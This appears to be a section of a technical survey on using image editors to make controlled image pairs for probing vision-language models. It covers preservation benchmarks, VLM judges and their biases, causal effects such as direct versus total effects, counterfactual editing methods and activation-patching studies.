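Older benchmarks often gave each edit a single score, so an editor could make up for careless changes with impressive ones. Several benchmarks from 2026 score preservation separately. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, gave 16 editors 1,200 requests modelled on ones that people had posted online. For each request, a judge model compared two editors' results. GPT-4o judged which one followed the request better, and PVC-Judge, a VLM that Jiang and colleagues had trained for the purpose, judged which one better preserved everything else. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. These are some of the ratings, with margins of error of up to 15 points:

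| Editor | Following the request | Preserving the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 | 846 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 | 1,108 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1,111 | 1,030 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 1,095 | 972 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | 1,007 | 1,070 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 849 | 840 |
| GLM-Image | 787 | 1,109 |

OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 was the best of the 16 editors at following requests and the second worst at preserving the picture. Its rating implies that it would lose to Nano Banana Pro on preservation about 82% of the time. GLM-Image came first on preservation and last on following requests because it hardly changes anything, which Jiang and colleagues call the "under-editing" trap. For probing a VLM, Nano Banana Pro looks like the best choice in this table. A researcher who picked the editor with the highest preservation score would get many pairs in which the image hadn't changed.

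Small targets are harder to edit. Hong and colleagues collected 1,889 editing requests about objects, most of which cover less than 1% of the picture. They score preservation at 100 if nothing else changed, 67 if one other object or detail changed, 33 if two or more did, and 0 if the whole scene became a different one.

| Editor | Following the request | Preserving the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.0 | 82.1 |
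| GPT-Image-1 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| Step1X-Edit | 42.7 | 68.1 |
| Bagel-Think | 35.6 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-Edit | 17.0 | 66.5 |

GPT-Image-1 typically changed at least two things besides the target. Hong and colleagues think that when it can't find a small object, it edits something else, whereas Bagel-Think leaves the image unchanged. Gemini 3 Pro's average score of 82.1 out of 100 means that between 18% and 54% of its edits had an unintended change, depending on how severe those changes were. The real share is probably higher because the scale ignores changes in lighting, grain and overall texture, so an edit that tinted the whole street green could still score 100.

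The best editors now do well on larger and simpler edits. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (Bai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 editors on a five-point scale. For preservation on general edits, such as adding or replacing an object, Nano Banana Pro scored 4.70 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored 4.39, compared with 1.34 for InstructPix2Pix from 2022. The two newer editors' scores fell to 4.58 and 3.93 when the edit changed an action, an emotion or an object's position. These benchmarks predate the editors of late 2026, such as Nano Banana 2.1 and OpenAI's Images 2.6.

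#### Pixels and judges disagree

All the preservation scores above depend on VLM judges. *CoCoEdit* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead measured changes to pixels outside a mask and got a different ranking. FLUX.1 Kontext preserved these pixels much better, with a PSNR of 24.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.83, compared with 19.5 dB and 0.66 for the September 2025 version of Qwen-Image-Edit. GEditBench v2 ranked the two models in the opposite order, with the same version of Qwen-Image-Edit 115 points ahead of Kontext on preservation.

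Both results could be right. The judges also consider whether the edited object kept its other features, while Wu and colleagues mask out that object. Perhaps Kontext leaves the background alone but redraws the person whose shirt it recolours. Qwen-Image-Edit may also shift or rescale pictures slightly, which sharply lowers PSNR and SSIM, as in the railings example. This can't fully explain Kontext's lead, though, because Kontext also did better on LPIPS (0.150 against 0.185). The two benchmarks also use different pictures and requests.

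Pixel scores are hard to compare between studies, even when they use the same measure. Wang and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.87 outside the edited region for the November 2025 version of Qwen-Image-Edit, but they used a different benchmark, with masks drawn by people. A better model may explain some of the gap between 0.66 and 0.87, but the scores also depend on how much fine texture the photographs have and how generously the mask covers the edit. An SSIM value therefore means little without a comparison on the same pictures.

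### Making editors preserve more

SR-Edit is a way of running an existing editor so that it changes less, without retraining it:

1. The program makes a quick provisional edit and subtracts it from the original.
2. It chooses the threshold that best separates large differences from small ones, cleans up specks and holes, and drops patches of fewer than 1,000 pixels. What remains is its estimate of the edited region.
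3. The editor continues, and at each denoising step the program pulls the unedited part of the picture back towards the original.
4. It repeats the process with a better provisional edit.

If $M$ is the estimated region, $\hat x_0$ the editor's current prediction of the finished picture and $x$ the original, the pull in step 3 is proportional to

$$-(1-M)\odot(\hat x_0 - x)$$

and gets stronger towards the end. On 578 edits from PIE-Bench, this raised Qwen-Image-Edit's SSIM outside the edited region from 0.87 to 0.94 and cut LPIPS by 43%. The mean squared error fell by only 18%. CLIP found the edited region about as close to the requested description as before, so the gain didn't come from doing less. The time per picture rose from 54 to 75 seconds.

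SR-Edit's drawback is that it identifies the edited region from what the editor changed. If the editor repaints a house while turning a car green, SR-Edit may treat the house as part of the edit and leave it uncorrected because the changed area is large. A small unrequested change is more likely to fall below the threshold and be corrected. The method can also preserve too much of the original image. In one failure, a cabin that should have become a tent turned into a mixture of the two, which would be useless as a corrupted image because the original concept is still there.

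Wu and colleagues instead retrained the editors with reinforcement learning, using a method called CoCoEdit. The editor makes several versions of each edit, and training favours those with the highest reward. The reward combines a VLM's rating of the edit with the PSNR and SSIM outside a mask. For Qwen-Image-Edit, PSNR rose from 19.5 to 22.3 dB, which means the typical error per pixel fell from about 27 levels out of 255 to about 20. SSIM rose from 0.66 to 0.77, and the VLM's rating of the edits also improved slightly.

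An earlier method, Edit-R1, used only the VLM's score as its reward. It raised FLUX.1 Kontext's rating from 6.3 to 7.1 out of 10, but PSNR fell from 24.2 to 19.0 dB. When Wu and colleagues weighted the VLM's score and pixel similarity equally, the editor eventually learned to return pictures unedited.

Chen and colleagues had a VLM list the requested changes that were missing and the changes nobody had requested, and rewarded the editor for keeping both lists short. This reduced the average pixel change outside the target by 8.4%, a useful but modest gain. When an edit fits inside a mask, pasting back the original pixels outside it works better. Preservation methods are more useful when no mask drawn in advance could cover the whole edit.

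### VLMs as judges of edits

Edit-R1's result suggests that VLM judges miss a lot of unrequested change. Yosef and colleagues tested this directly. Crowd workers inspected 783 edits from MagicBrush, an older dataset, and found significant artefacts in 38% and mild ones in another 57%. Nine VLMs answered questions about the same edits. GPT-4o was the best at judging whether an edit had significant artefacts, with 65.7% accuracy, and most of the others were close to 50%.

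When asked to list every difference between the two pictures, people found six per edit on average and the models found between one and three. GPT-4o found only 12% of the differences people listed, and 60% of the ones it reported matched nothing on their list. Yosef and colleagues concluded that none of the models could assess edits effectively. These models are now old, but newer ones are still worse at judging preservation than whether an edit followed the request. Bai and colleagues asked models which of two edits was better, using only pairs on which all five experts agreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right edit in 83% of pairs that tested whether the edit followed the request, but in only 60% of pairs that tested preservation. GPT-4.1 was right in 75% and 48%, respectively.

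Jiang and colleagues report better results on their own set of 3,506 pairs, where GPT-5.1 agreed with experts about preservation 77% of the time and PVC-Judge 82%. Their pairs compared versions from different editors, while Bai and colleagues also compared versions from the same editor, which are presumably more alike. A researcher who picks the best of ten versions of an edit has to make these harder same-editor comparisons. PVC-Judge may also share some of the weaknesses of pixel measures, because its training examples were chosen partly with SSIM and LPIPS.

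In an example from Hong and colleagues, an edit changed a dustpan's shape as well as its colour. People noticed the change in shape, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 both rated the edit flawless. In another picture with several unintended changes, Gemini detected one and GPT-4.1 detected none.

#### An audit for bias

A judge may also respond to things unrelated to the edit. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) took 1,196 edits and added 13 irrelevant cues, such as a brighter picture, a watermark or a claim that most other evaluators had liked the result. They compared ratings with and without each cue for five judges: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-plus and a scoring method that runs on GPT-4o.

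Huang and colleagues first measured how much a judge's ratings vary when it rates the same thing repeatedly. On a ten-point scale for preservation of detail, Kimi K2.5's ratings varied by about 0.2 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by about 1.5. With a judge as variable as Gemini, an edit check that rejects every score below 7, for example, would make many of its decisions at random.

The invented majority opinion raised ratings from all five judges. The order of the pictures mattered even more. When the judges chose between two edits, swapping the order reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-plus's decisions, while repeating the question in the same order reversed 10.5%. The other judges were less extreme, but all reversed more decisions after a swap than after a repeat. The simplest protection is to ask in both orders and accept only answers that agree, though this discards many pairs.

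One of the headline results is less convincing as evidence of bias. A sticker covering at most 4% of the edited picture shifted ratings more than any change to the whole picture did. GPT-5.5's preservation rating moved by 1.95 points, compared with about 0.9 on a repeat. Huang and colleagues count this as bias because the sticker doesn't affect the requested edit, which they confirmed with people and other models. But the sticker is an object that wasn't in the original, so a judge should lower the picture's preservation rating, and this sensitivity is desirable for checking matched pairs.

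### When the judge shares the probed model's blind spots

A weak judge is a bigger problem when it has the same weaknesses as the VLM under study. Suppose a researcher is testing whether a VLM can tell which way a dog is facing. The researcher asks the editor to turn the dog around, but the edited image shows it facing the same way as before. A judge that is bad at telling left from right accepts the edit. The VLM has the same weakness and answers as if the dog had turned, so the researcher wrongly marks its answer correct.

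If 20 of 100 edits fail and the judge misses 30% of the failures, six failed edits get through. If the probed model also misreads 30% of failed edits, independently of the judge, about two of those six will count as successes. If the two models make the same mistakes, all six will, which inflates the probed model's score on the kinds of edits it misreads.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Many VLMs use CLIP or a similar encoder and may share its blind spots, and models that learned from similar captions may have similar gaps.

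An unrequested change can affect the probed model even if neither the judge nor that model reports it. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that shifting a picture by a few pixels can change a VLM's answer, and a judge would have little reason to list such a shift as a difference. A change can also alter the model's internal activity, and therefore a patching map, without affecting any answer.

Selecting the best-scoring version of an edit makes the problem worse, because the more versions a researcher generates, the more likely it is that the top one got its score through a flaw in the judge. Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in training. When they rewarded the editor only for avoiding unrequested changes, it ended up producing pure noise, in which the VLM detected almost no unrequested changes. They warn in their limitations section that the reward can be no better than the VLM's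 perception.

A program without these blind spots can find the changes, leaving the VLM only to describe them. Hong and colleagues gave their judge tools that subtract one picture from the other, then crop and enlarge the patches that differ. This brought its ratings closer to those of people. The tools help with vanished birds and reshaped dustpans, but a judge that confuses left and right will still do so on an enlarged crop. For concepts that VLMs are known to find difficult, people need to check the edits, unless the scene is rendered by a program that records which way the dog is facing.

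## Can one concept be changed on its own?

To check an edit, a researcher has to know what should have changed, and some requests don't make that clear. Suppose the request is to turn a bearded man into a woman. Removing the beard changes a second feature, but keeping it produces a kind of image that is rare in VLM training data. Similarly, switching off the only lamp in a room would also darken the walls, so an editor that changes only the bulb produces an unrealistic scene.

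*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* assumes in its equations that one concept can be set without changing any others. For example, to measure how the concept "male" affects a classifier that recognises doctors, the ideal edit would replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. The assumption fails when concepts exclude each other, as night and daylight do in a scene.

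An unclear request can also have more than one effect. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give the example of diets that lower total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL. In their example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Two people can have the same medium total, but the risk of heart disease is 10% with high HDL and low LDL, and 80% with the proportions reversed. A randomised trial of one diet would produce a single number and would not show that another diet could have produced a very different one. "Turn the man into a woman" is ambiguous in the same way. One editor may change only the face, while another adds long hair and make-up, and a researcher who uses just one of them will still report "the effect of gender".

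Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection. Causal diagrams treat sex as a trait distinct from the things it causes, such as which university department a person applies to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, so one can't change them separately and still be talking about the same category. Their subject was discrimination, but a similar problem arises with photographs. A VLM can judge gender only from a person's appearance, so if the researcher holds the beard, hair, clothes, face and body fixed, there is nothing left to edit. The researcher therefore has to state which visible features make up a change of gender. The lamp is easier because the state of the bulb and the brightness of the walls are clearly separate.

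### Direct and total effects

The lamp can affect a VLM's answer in two ways:

$$X \rightarrow Y \qquad\qquad X \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

$X$ is the state of the bulb, $Z$ the brightness of the rest of the room, and $Y$ a number read off the model, such as the lead of "yes" over "no" when the question is "Is the lamp on?" Write $x^*$ for the original state (on) and $x$ for the new one (off). Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines three quantities that apply here:

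- The total effect, $Y_x - Y_{x^*}$. The lamp goes off and the room darkens as it would in reality.
- The controlled direct effect, $Y_{xz} - Y_{x^*z}$. The lamp goes off while the room stays at a brightness $z$ that the researcher has chosen.
- The natural direct effect, $Y_{x,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$. The lamp goes off while the room keeps the brightness it had with the lamp on.

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the natural direct effect to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland, who called it the pure direct effect.

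Suppose a VLM gives these scores on four versions of one photograph:

| | Room bright | Room dark |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 5 | 1 |
| Lamp off | 2 | −4 |

The total effect is −4 − 5 = −9. The natural direct effect is 2 − 5 = −3, so most of the drop depends on the darker room. The controlled direct effect with the room dark throughout is −4 − 1 = −5.

A researcher who wants to know whether the VLM uses the bulb needs the direct effect. The total effect is how much the model's answer would change if someone actually switched off the lamp. If the room also darkens between the two images used for activation patching, the resulting map will include heads that respond to dark walls. Those heads are relevant to how the model handles real rooms, but not to a study of the bulb alone.

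Pearl illustrates direct effects with examples from law and medicine. In a discrimination case, a court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else the same. In medicine, the natural direct effect is hard to measure because doctors can rarely test the same patient both with and without the treatment. This difficulty doesn't arise with a VLM, because it can answer the same question about all four pictures.

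Making the pictures is the hard part. For the natural direct effect, the researcher can keep the room as bright as it is in the original photograph, but the total effect requires knowing how dark the room would become, which the photograph doesn't show.

### What labelled photographs can't settle

Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels almost never determine such consequences, however many examples a generator learns from.

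One approach models a photograph as the result of two stages. First, a causal process sets the features of the scene. Some of these have labels, such as age, gender and grey hair, and others don't, such as wrinkles or a smile. Then a function turns all the features into pixels. In the main example, age affects grey hair, which 40% of the old people have, compared with 20% of the young. Age and gender don't affect each other, but the dataset happens to contain mostly older men and younger women, so a generator that follows correlations may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older.

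When an edit makes a young man without grey hair old, whether his hair should turn grey depends on why age and grey hair are linked in the dataset. If ageing itself turns hair grey, his hair should change in 40% of cases under the causal process that Pan and Bareinboim specify. If a hidden factor instead determines both who is old and who has grey hair, changing his age would never change his hair. Both processes produce exactly the same photographs with the same labels, so a generator can fit the data perfectly and still make the wrong edit.

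Their other, more surprising impossibility result is that the edited image is not determined even when the researcher knows the causal diagram, including the arrow from age to grey hair. There are two reasons for this.

The unlabelled features are one difficulty. If half the people of each age in the dataset smile, ageing might have no effect on smiling, or it might make everyone who smiled when young stop and everyone else start. Half would smile in either case. The second possibility is absurd, but neither the data nor the diagram rules it out.

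Group averages also don't show what would happen to an individual. In the example, 20 of 100 young people have grey hair, as do 40 of 100 old people. If all 20 grey-haired young people would stay grey if made old, then 20 of the other 80 must turn grey, which is 25%. If all 20 would lose their grey hair, then 40 of the other 80 must turn grey, which is 50%. The data and the diagram allow any figure in this range.

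These results show that the answer can't be found without added assumptions, but in practice such assumptions can be reasonable. Nobody expects grey hair to turn dark again with age, and assuming that it doesn't fixes the answer at 25%.

### A weaker guarantee

Pan and Bareinboim therefore set a weaker standard. The user lists the features that matter, and the edit must change those features with a probability inside the range that the data and the diagram allow. If the list contains only age and gender, the gender must stay the same, but the hair may change in any way. If the list also includes hair colour, between 25% and 50% of the edits should produce grey hair. An editor that changes only the age never produces grey hair, so it fails. They prove that any generator that fits the data and is consistent with the diagram meets this standard.

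Preserving only the listed attributes is a weakness when probing a VLM, because anything else in the image may change. An edit guaranteed to preserve age, gender and hair could still change the background.

Pan and Bareinboim tested the idea on handwritten digits coloured red or green, some with a blue bar across the top. In this artificial dataset, higher digits tend to be red, but neither feature causes the other. A higher digit does make the bar less likely. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave it red, and should remove the bar at least 66% of the time. A generator that followed correlations often changed the colour and hardly ever removed the bar. Another, which treated the features as independent, kept both the colour and the bar. Pan and Bareinboim's generator stayed within the bounds in all four runs.

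They also used both generators to remove the bar from a green 1. The generator with independent features did as well as theirs, because the bar affects nothing else. When a concept has no visible consequences, its direct and total effects are the same, so a careful ordinary edit gives both. The colour of a mug is close to such a concept, since it affects little besides reflections.

#### From digits to Stable Diffusion

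That generator had to learn from labelled images. Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, adapted the approach to a pretrained Stable Diffusion model, without retraining it. Their example is a photograph of a woman in a sunny garden, which the user wants to make rainy. They set three requirements:

1. The weather must become rainy.
2. Features that the weather doesn't affect, such as the woman's age and pose, must stay the same.
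3. Features that the weather does affect, such as shadows and whether she holds an umbrella, must change with the right probability.

Common editing methods usually aim for the first two and treat any further change as an error. One method that prioritises preservation kept the sharp shadows of a sunny day and did not add an umbrella.

The new method inverts the photograph into noise, then denoises it while mixing the old and new prompts in proportions that vary from step to step. To find those proportions, it compares a push from sun towards rain with a push from rain back towards sun. An unwanted change, such as different trees, tends to appear in both pushes and cancels when the method subtracts one from the other. The umbrella appears only in the push towards rain, so it remains after the subtraction. The mathematical argument for this cancellation covers a simplified case in which every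 feature has two values.

The guarantee covers a feature only if the edited concept affects it directly and the edit doesn't alter the feature's other causes. It also depends on a diagram that someone has to draw. In one edit, a person moves from a grocery shop to a garden and the shopping bag disappears, because the diagram has an arrow from the place to the bag. People do carry shopping through gardens, so removing the bag is reasonable only if that arrow is justified. The evidence on photographs is also thin, since the main results are three example edits.

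### When the editor has learned the wrong link

Most editors have no causal diagram, only the correlations in their training data, so editing one concept can also change another and spoil the experiment. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so the two often appear together in chest X-rays. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that removing the pneumothorax with LANCE's method, which uses no mask, also removed the drain.

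This is arguably a correct picture of what would have happened without the disease, since a healthy patient wouldn't have needed a drain. But Pérez-García and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier detects the collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or only the drain. They needed X-rays that showed a drain but no pneumothorax, and their real test set had only 16.

Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*. When they prompted a model to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker but left the patient's other devices in place. The training labels mentioned only "support devices", so the model had learned the link between enlarged hearts and pacemakers from the images. They point out that patients can need a pacemaker for other reasons, which an X-ray may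 not show. They see such unintended changes as a way to discover hidden correlations in a dataset, which is sensible, but the same changes would ruin a matched pair.

#### Two masks

For the collapsed lung, RadEdit's edit mask covers the pneumothorax and its keep mask covers the drain. The program inverts the X-ray and saves the intermediate states $\hat x_t$. At each denoising step, it follows the prompt only inside the edit mask:

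$$\epsilon_t = m_{\text{edit}}\odot\epsilon_{\text{guided}} + (1-m_{\text{edit}})\odot\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$$

It then uses the saved states to restore the original inside the keep mask, with the same blending rule as ordinary masked editing. The area outside both masks can still change, which avoids a hard seam.

The generator was trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. An automatic filter removed poor edits, leaving 628 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax. Pérez-García and colleagues ran a similar test for COVID-19. All the positive X-rays in that test's training set came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the source. The researchers edited the disease out of 2,774 positive images and left everything outside the diseased areas unchanged.

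For each disease, they tested a classifier trained on the biased data and a second one that they expected to be more robust:

| Classifier | Correct on real images, % | Correct on edited images, % |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, biased | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax, more robust | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| COVID-19, biased | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19, more robust | 74.4 | 76.0 |

The biased pneumothorax classifier still detected pneumothorax in 82% of the X-rays from which the editor had removed it. The more robust classifiers serve as a control, because they should also have done badly if the edits had failed or had left artefacts that look like disease. Performance did not drop for COVID-19, but it dropped by 12 points for pneumothorax. This could mean that the more robust pneumothorax classifier also relies on drains to some extent, or that some of the edits were poor.

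The RadEdit paper also tests whether the edits moved the anatomy. It adds fluid to X-rays of healthy lungs, has a segmentation model outline the lungs, and compares the result with the true outline from before the edit. The overlap was 95.5 out of 100 on the original X-rays, 93.9 after RadEdit and 80.1 after LANCE's method with the same type of inversion.

Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out unwanted changes. Their approach also requires the linked features to occupy mostly separate regions. A keep mask can protect a chest drain, but it works less well for a beard because it would also preserve the jaw underneath.

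### Letting a VLM predict the consequences

Somebody has to decide which features belong in each mask, or draw the arrows in the diagram. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (Komanduri and Wu, 2026) uses a VLM for this. Qwen3-VL lists the main concepts in a picture, draws a causal diagram of them, proposes three changes, and works out what else would change as a result. Stable Diffusion XL then makes the edit, using a separate prompt for each consequence and masks derived from the attention maps. In one example, changing the gender also changes the facial hair. Changing the weather from rainy to dry also dries the person's wet hair.

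The pipeline was evaluated on 75 celebrity portraits and 75 photographs from COCO. A VLM checked each edited picture for a list of features it should contain, and LPIPS measured how much the picture differed from the original (lower is closer).

| Method | Checklist score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.767 | 0.480 |
| DDPM inversion | 0.705 | 0.214 |
| Komanduri and Wu | 0.808 | 0.187 |

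The pipeline did better on both measures, but neither tests the causal reasoning. The checklist comes from the planning VLM's predictions, so a picture scores well if it matches the plan, even if the plan is wrong. If the VLM predicted that a woman must have long hair, adding long hair would raise the score. No human ratings or known causal diagrams provided an independent check. The comparison also leaves out the instruction-based editors that most researchers would now use.

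This pipeline would probably fail on the lamp, because its instructions tell the planning VLM to leave out concepts related to lighting. More generally, the planning VLM may share the stereotypes of the VLM under study. An experiment on gender would then add the hair and clothes that the VLM under study associates with women, and so overstate that model's response to the face.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

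In many experiments, the researcher doesn't need to predict what else a change would affect and can stipulate what stays fixed, as in Pearl's controlled direct effect. "Does the answer change if only the bulb changes?" is a clear question about a VLM, even though no real room behaves that way. Spirtes and Scheines also allow an experimenter to set variables to values that never occur in the population. However, the researcher has to report the stipulation with the result. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025), which explains face classifiers through a causal model of concepts, stresses that people must interpret an explanation in the same context that produced it. A result such as "changing gender altered 30% of the answers" means little without a list of the features that changed.

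An impossible-looking image is unlike the model's usual inputs, so the model might react to the oddity itself, as it might with a dead bulb in a brightly lit room or a blue strawberry. The same objection applies more strongly to noise. Careful choice of photographs can often avoid the problem. If the man is already clean-shaven, there is no beard to keep or remove. If sunlight fills the room, switching off the lamp should barely darken the walls. The results then apply only to clean-shaven men and sunlit rooms, which may be acceptable in a study of how a model recognises faces or lamps.

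A researcher who can make all four versions of the picture can also reduce the effect of strangeness. In the bright room, switching the lamp off makes a normal picture strange, and the score changed by −3. In the dark room, switching the lamp off makes a strange picture normal, and the score changed by −5. If strangeness shifts the score by the same amount in both strange pictures, that amount is added to the first change and subtracted from the second, so it cancels in their average of −4.

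## Do the findings depend on how the image was changed?

Researchers can add noise to a photograph, swap it for another or edit it to get a second image for comparison. A finding about the VLM itself should hold across these methods. Few studies have tested more than one method with the same model, questions and measurements, so most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in several ways at once.

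### Three ways to corrupt BLIP's input

NOTICE comes closest to a direct test. Golovanevsky and colleagues ran activation patching on BLIP with questions from SVO-Probes. They produced the corrupted run in three ways: by adding Gaussian noise to the image, by substituting a real photograph whose label differs in one element, and by inpainting the original. They restored one module at a time (a layer's MLP block or one of its attention modules) and plotted the effects as heatmaps, with a row for each token and a column for each layer.

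With noise, the last MLP block was the only one that stood out, much as Palit and colleagues had found. The middle layers stood out with both the real pairs and the inpainted images.

Real pairs and inpainting both produce a peak in the middle layers. The peak probably doesn't come from the background differences in real pairs, because inpainting keeps most of the background, or from the generator's artefacts, because real pairs have none. It could still come from something the two methods share, such as the two-option questions.

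The case that noise gave the wrong answer is weaker. Golovanevsky and colleagues call noise unreliable partly because earlier work on language models had pointed to the middle layers. But Meng and colleagues, whose GPT-2 XL study is among the works cited, used noise to find their middle-layer peak. They added it only to the subject's name, whereas the noise in BLIP covered the whole image. The results may therefore depend more on how much of the input the noise covers than on the use of noise itself. Adding noise only to the image patches that show the puppy would help to separate these two explanations.

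The strength of the noise matters too. Wang and colleagues compared the CLIP embeddings of photographs before and after adding noise. For their colour questions, the cosine similarity was 0.88 with the weakest noise, not far below the 0.92 for their masked edits, and 0.34 with the strongest.

Golovanevsky and colleagues compared the heatmaps by eye and gave no similarity score. Two maps can look alike because the same few tokens dominate every map of that model, whatever the corruption. Maps of whole layers can also look alike when different heads within a layer produce the effect.

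Correlating the head scores from the two methods would be more informative, but the result needs a baseline. A researcher can get one by splitting the real pairs in half and correlating the scores from each half. If the halves correlate at 0.9, then a correlation of 0.85 between inpainted images and real pairs would mean the choice between them hardly matters. It would matter a great deal if that correlation were only 0.4, even if both heatmaps were still brightest in the middle. This test would take little compute for BLIP, since each of NOTICE's patching experiments on it took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics card. Each experiment on LLaVA took about four days.

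### Two lists of heads in LLaVA-1.5

NOTICE and V-SEAM both studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model has 1,024 attention heads, so one can check whether they name the same ones. The table of Golovanevsky and colleagues lists 21: twelve that mattered when the photograph changed, two that mattered when the text changed, and seven that mattered for both. Wang and colleagues list the ten most helpful and ten most harmful heads for each of seven kinds of question, which comes to 83 different heads. The two lists have no head in common. (NOTICE's text and table disagree about the number of one head in layer 28, but V-SEAM names neither candidate.)

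Two random lists of these lengths would share 1.7 heads on average, and would share none about one time in six. The comparison therefore supports neither list, but it isn't strong evidence that they conflict.

The lists differ more clearly in depth. All of NOTICE's heads are in layers 14 to 31, while 63 of V-SEAM's 83 are in layers 0 to 13. The measurements could explain this without any help from the images:

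| | NOTICE | V-SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Question | choice between two words | yes or no |
| Images used to rank heads | pairs of photographs | original photographs only |
| Operation on a head | restore its output from the clean run | replace its output with the average of the layer's other heads |
| Where in the input | at "Assistant:" only | at every position |
| Measure | logit difference | probability of the right answer |

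An early attention head may act on the image tokens or the words of the question. Removing the head at every position will reveal that effect, but patching it only at "Assistant:" won't. V-SEAM's edited images can't have affected its list of heads, because the ranking didn't use them.

Changing only the kind of question can change which heads are listed. V-SEAM's ten helpful heads for colour and its ten for spatial relations don't overlap, even though the model and the formulas are the same. Head 11 in layer 0 is helpful for colour and for all three kinds of object, but harmful for both kinds of relation. In the ranking, 12 of the 83 heads are number 11 in their layer, where one would expect two or three. A head's number is an arbitrary label, so this may be a coincidence, but it could also be an artefact of the procedure.

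The studies also disagree about what LLaVA's heads do. NOTICE concludes that self-attention in LLaVA does not tie words to regions of the image. In V-SEAM, for questions about animals, 84% of the helpful heads' attention fell inside the box around the relevant object, compared with 7% for the harmful heads. For questions about actions, the figures were 87% and 16%. The two studies' lists of heads don't overlap, so each may describe its own heads correctly, but V-SEAM's figures are a reason to doubt NOTICE's general claim about LLaVA.

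### What patching studies compared in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one way to produce the corrupted run. Liu and colleagues added noise to all the visual tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the tokens. They used 1,000 questions about objects that were absent from the picture but often appear in such scenes, and counted a "yes" as a hallucination.

They restored one attention or MLP module at a time and compared its effect on questions the model answered correctly with its effect on hallucinations. They call the modules that helped more on correct answers the grounding pathway, and these are mostly in the middle and later layers. The hallucination pathway consists of modules with a larger effect during hallucinations, concentrated in early layers and at both ends of the network.

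Liu and colleagues then scaled down the output of the hallucination modules while the models processed images without added noise. On 400 new questions, hallucinations fell by 40% to 76% across the five VLMs, and accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. Scaling down random modules tended to increase hallucinations slightly. These results are a good answer to the worry that noise pushes a model into unnatural states, because the modules they found using noisy images also affected hallucinations on ordinary images.

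It is less clear that the modules specifically cause hallucination. In LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0% "at no accuracy cost". If accuracy stayed level while hallucinations fell, the model must have missed more of the objects that were present, so part of the effect may be a general shift towards answering "no".

*Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) tests noise on 200 questions and image swaps on a different set of 300 pairs, so a difference between the two results could come from the questions rather than from how the image was changed. The paper also reports that a difference between models in the early layers, first seen with noise, appears again when visual tokens are deleted. This extends the result to another kind of damage but doesn't show that it holds for natural images.

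#### Ordinary and recoloured objects

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used the recoloured objects of Visual CounterFact to study why a VLM might call a blue banana yellow. They found that a simple classifier could read an object's colour from early layers of all ten VLMs they studied, and that it worked about as well when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. They conclude that the models encode the banana's blue colour, but that their prior knowledge of bananas overrides it.

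To test this causally, they copied activations from the run on the yellow banana into the run on the blue one, at a single layer, for 100 images in each of nine models:

| Positions overwritten | Answers that changed from the picture's colour to the typical one |
|---|---|
| All | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The first row does not show that the chosen layer is special. Overwriting every position at any layer gives the later layers exactly what they would have received from the yellow banana picture, so they must produce the same first word as they would for that picture. The 60–84% therefore measures how often the two pictures led to the two expected answers.

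The other rows show that at the chosen layer, the difference between blue and yellow was still almost entirely in the image tokens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the last row to mean that patching the last token, the standard method for language models, fails in VLMs. More likely, the colour information had not yet reached that position, since patching the last token worked in later layers in another 2026 study.

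#### One image, two questions

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) kept the image the same and changed the question. They showed five VLMs a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. They then patched activations at the last token from one run into the other and identified the attention heads with the largest effects. Switching off the main group, 1.6% to 3.8% of a model's heads, changed 68% to 96% of the answers from memory but at most 7.5% of the answers from the picture. They conclude that VLMs report what they see by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

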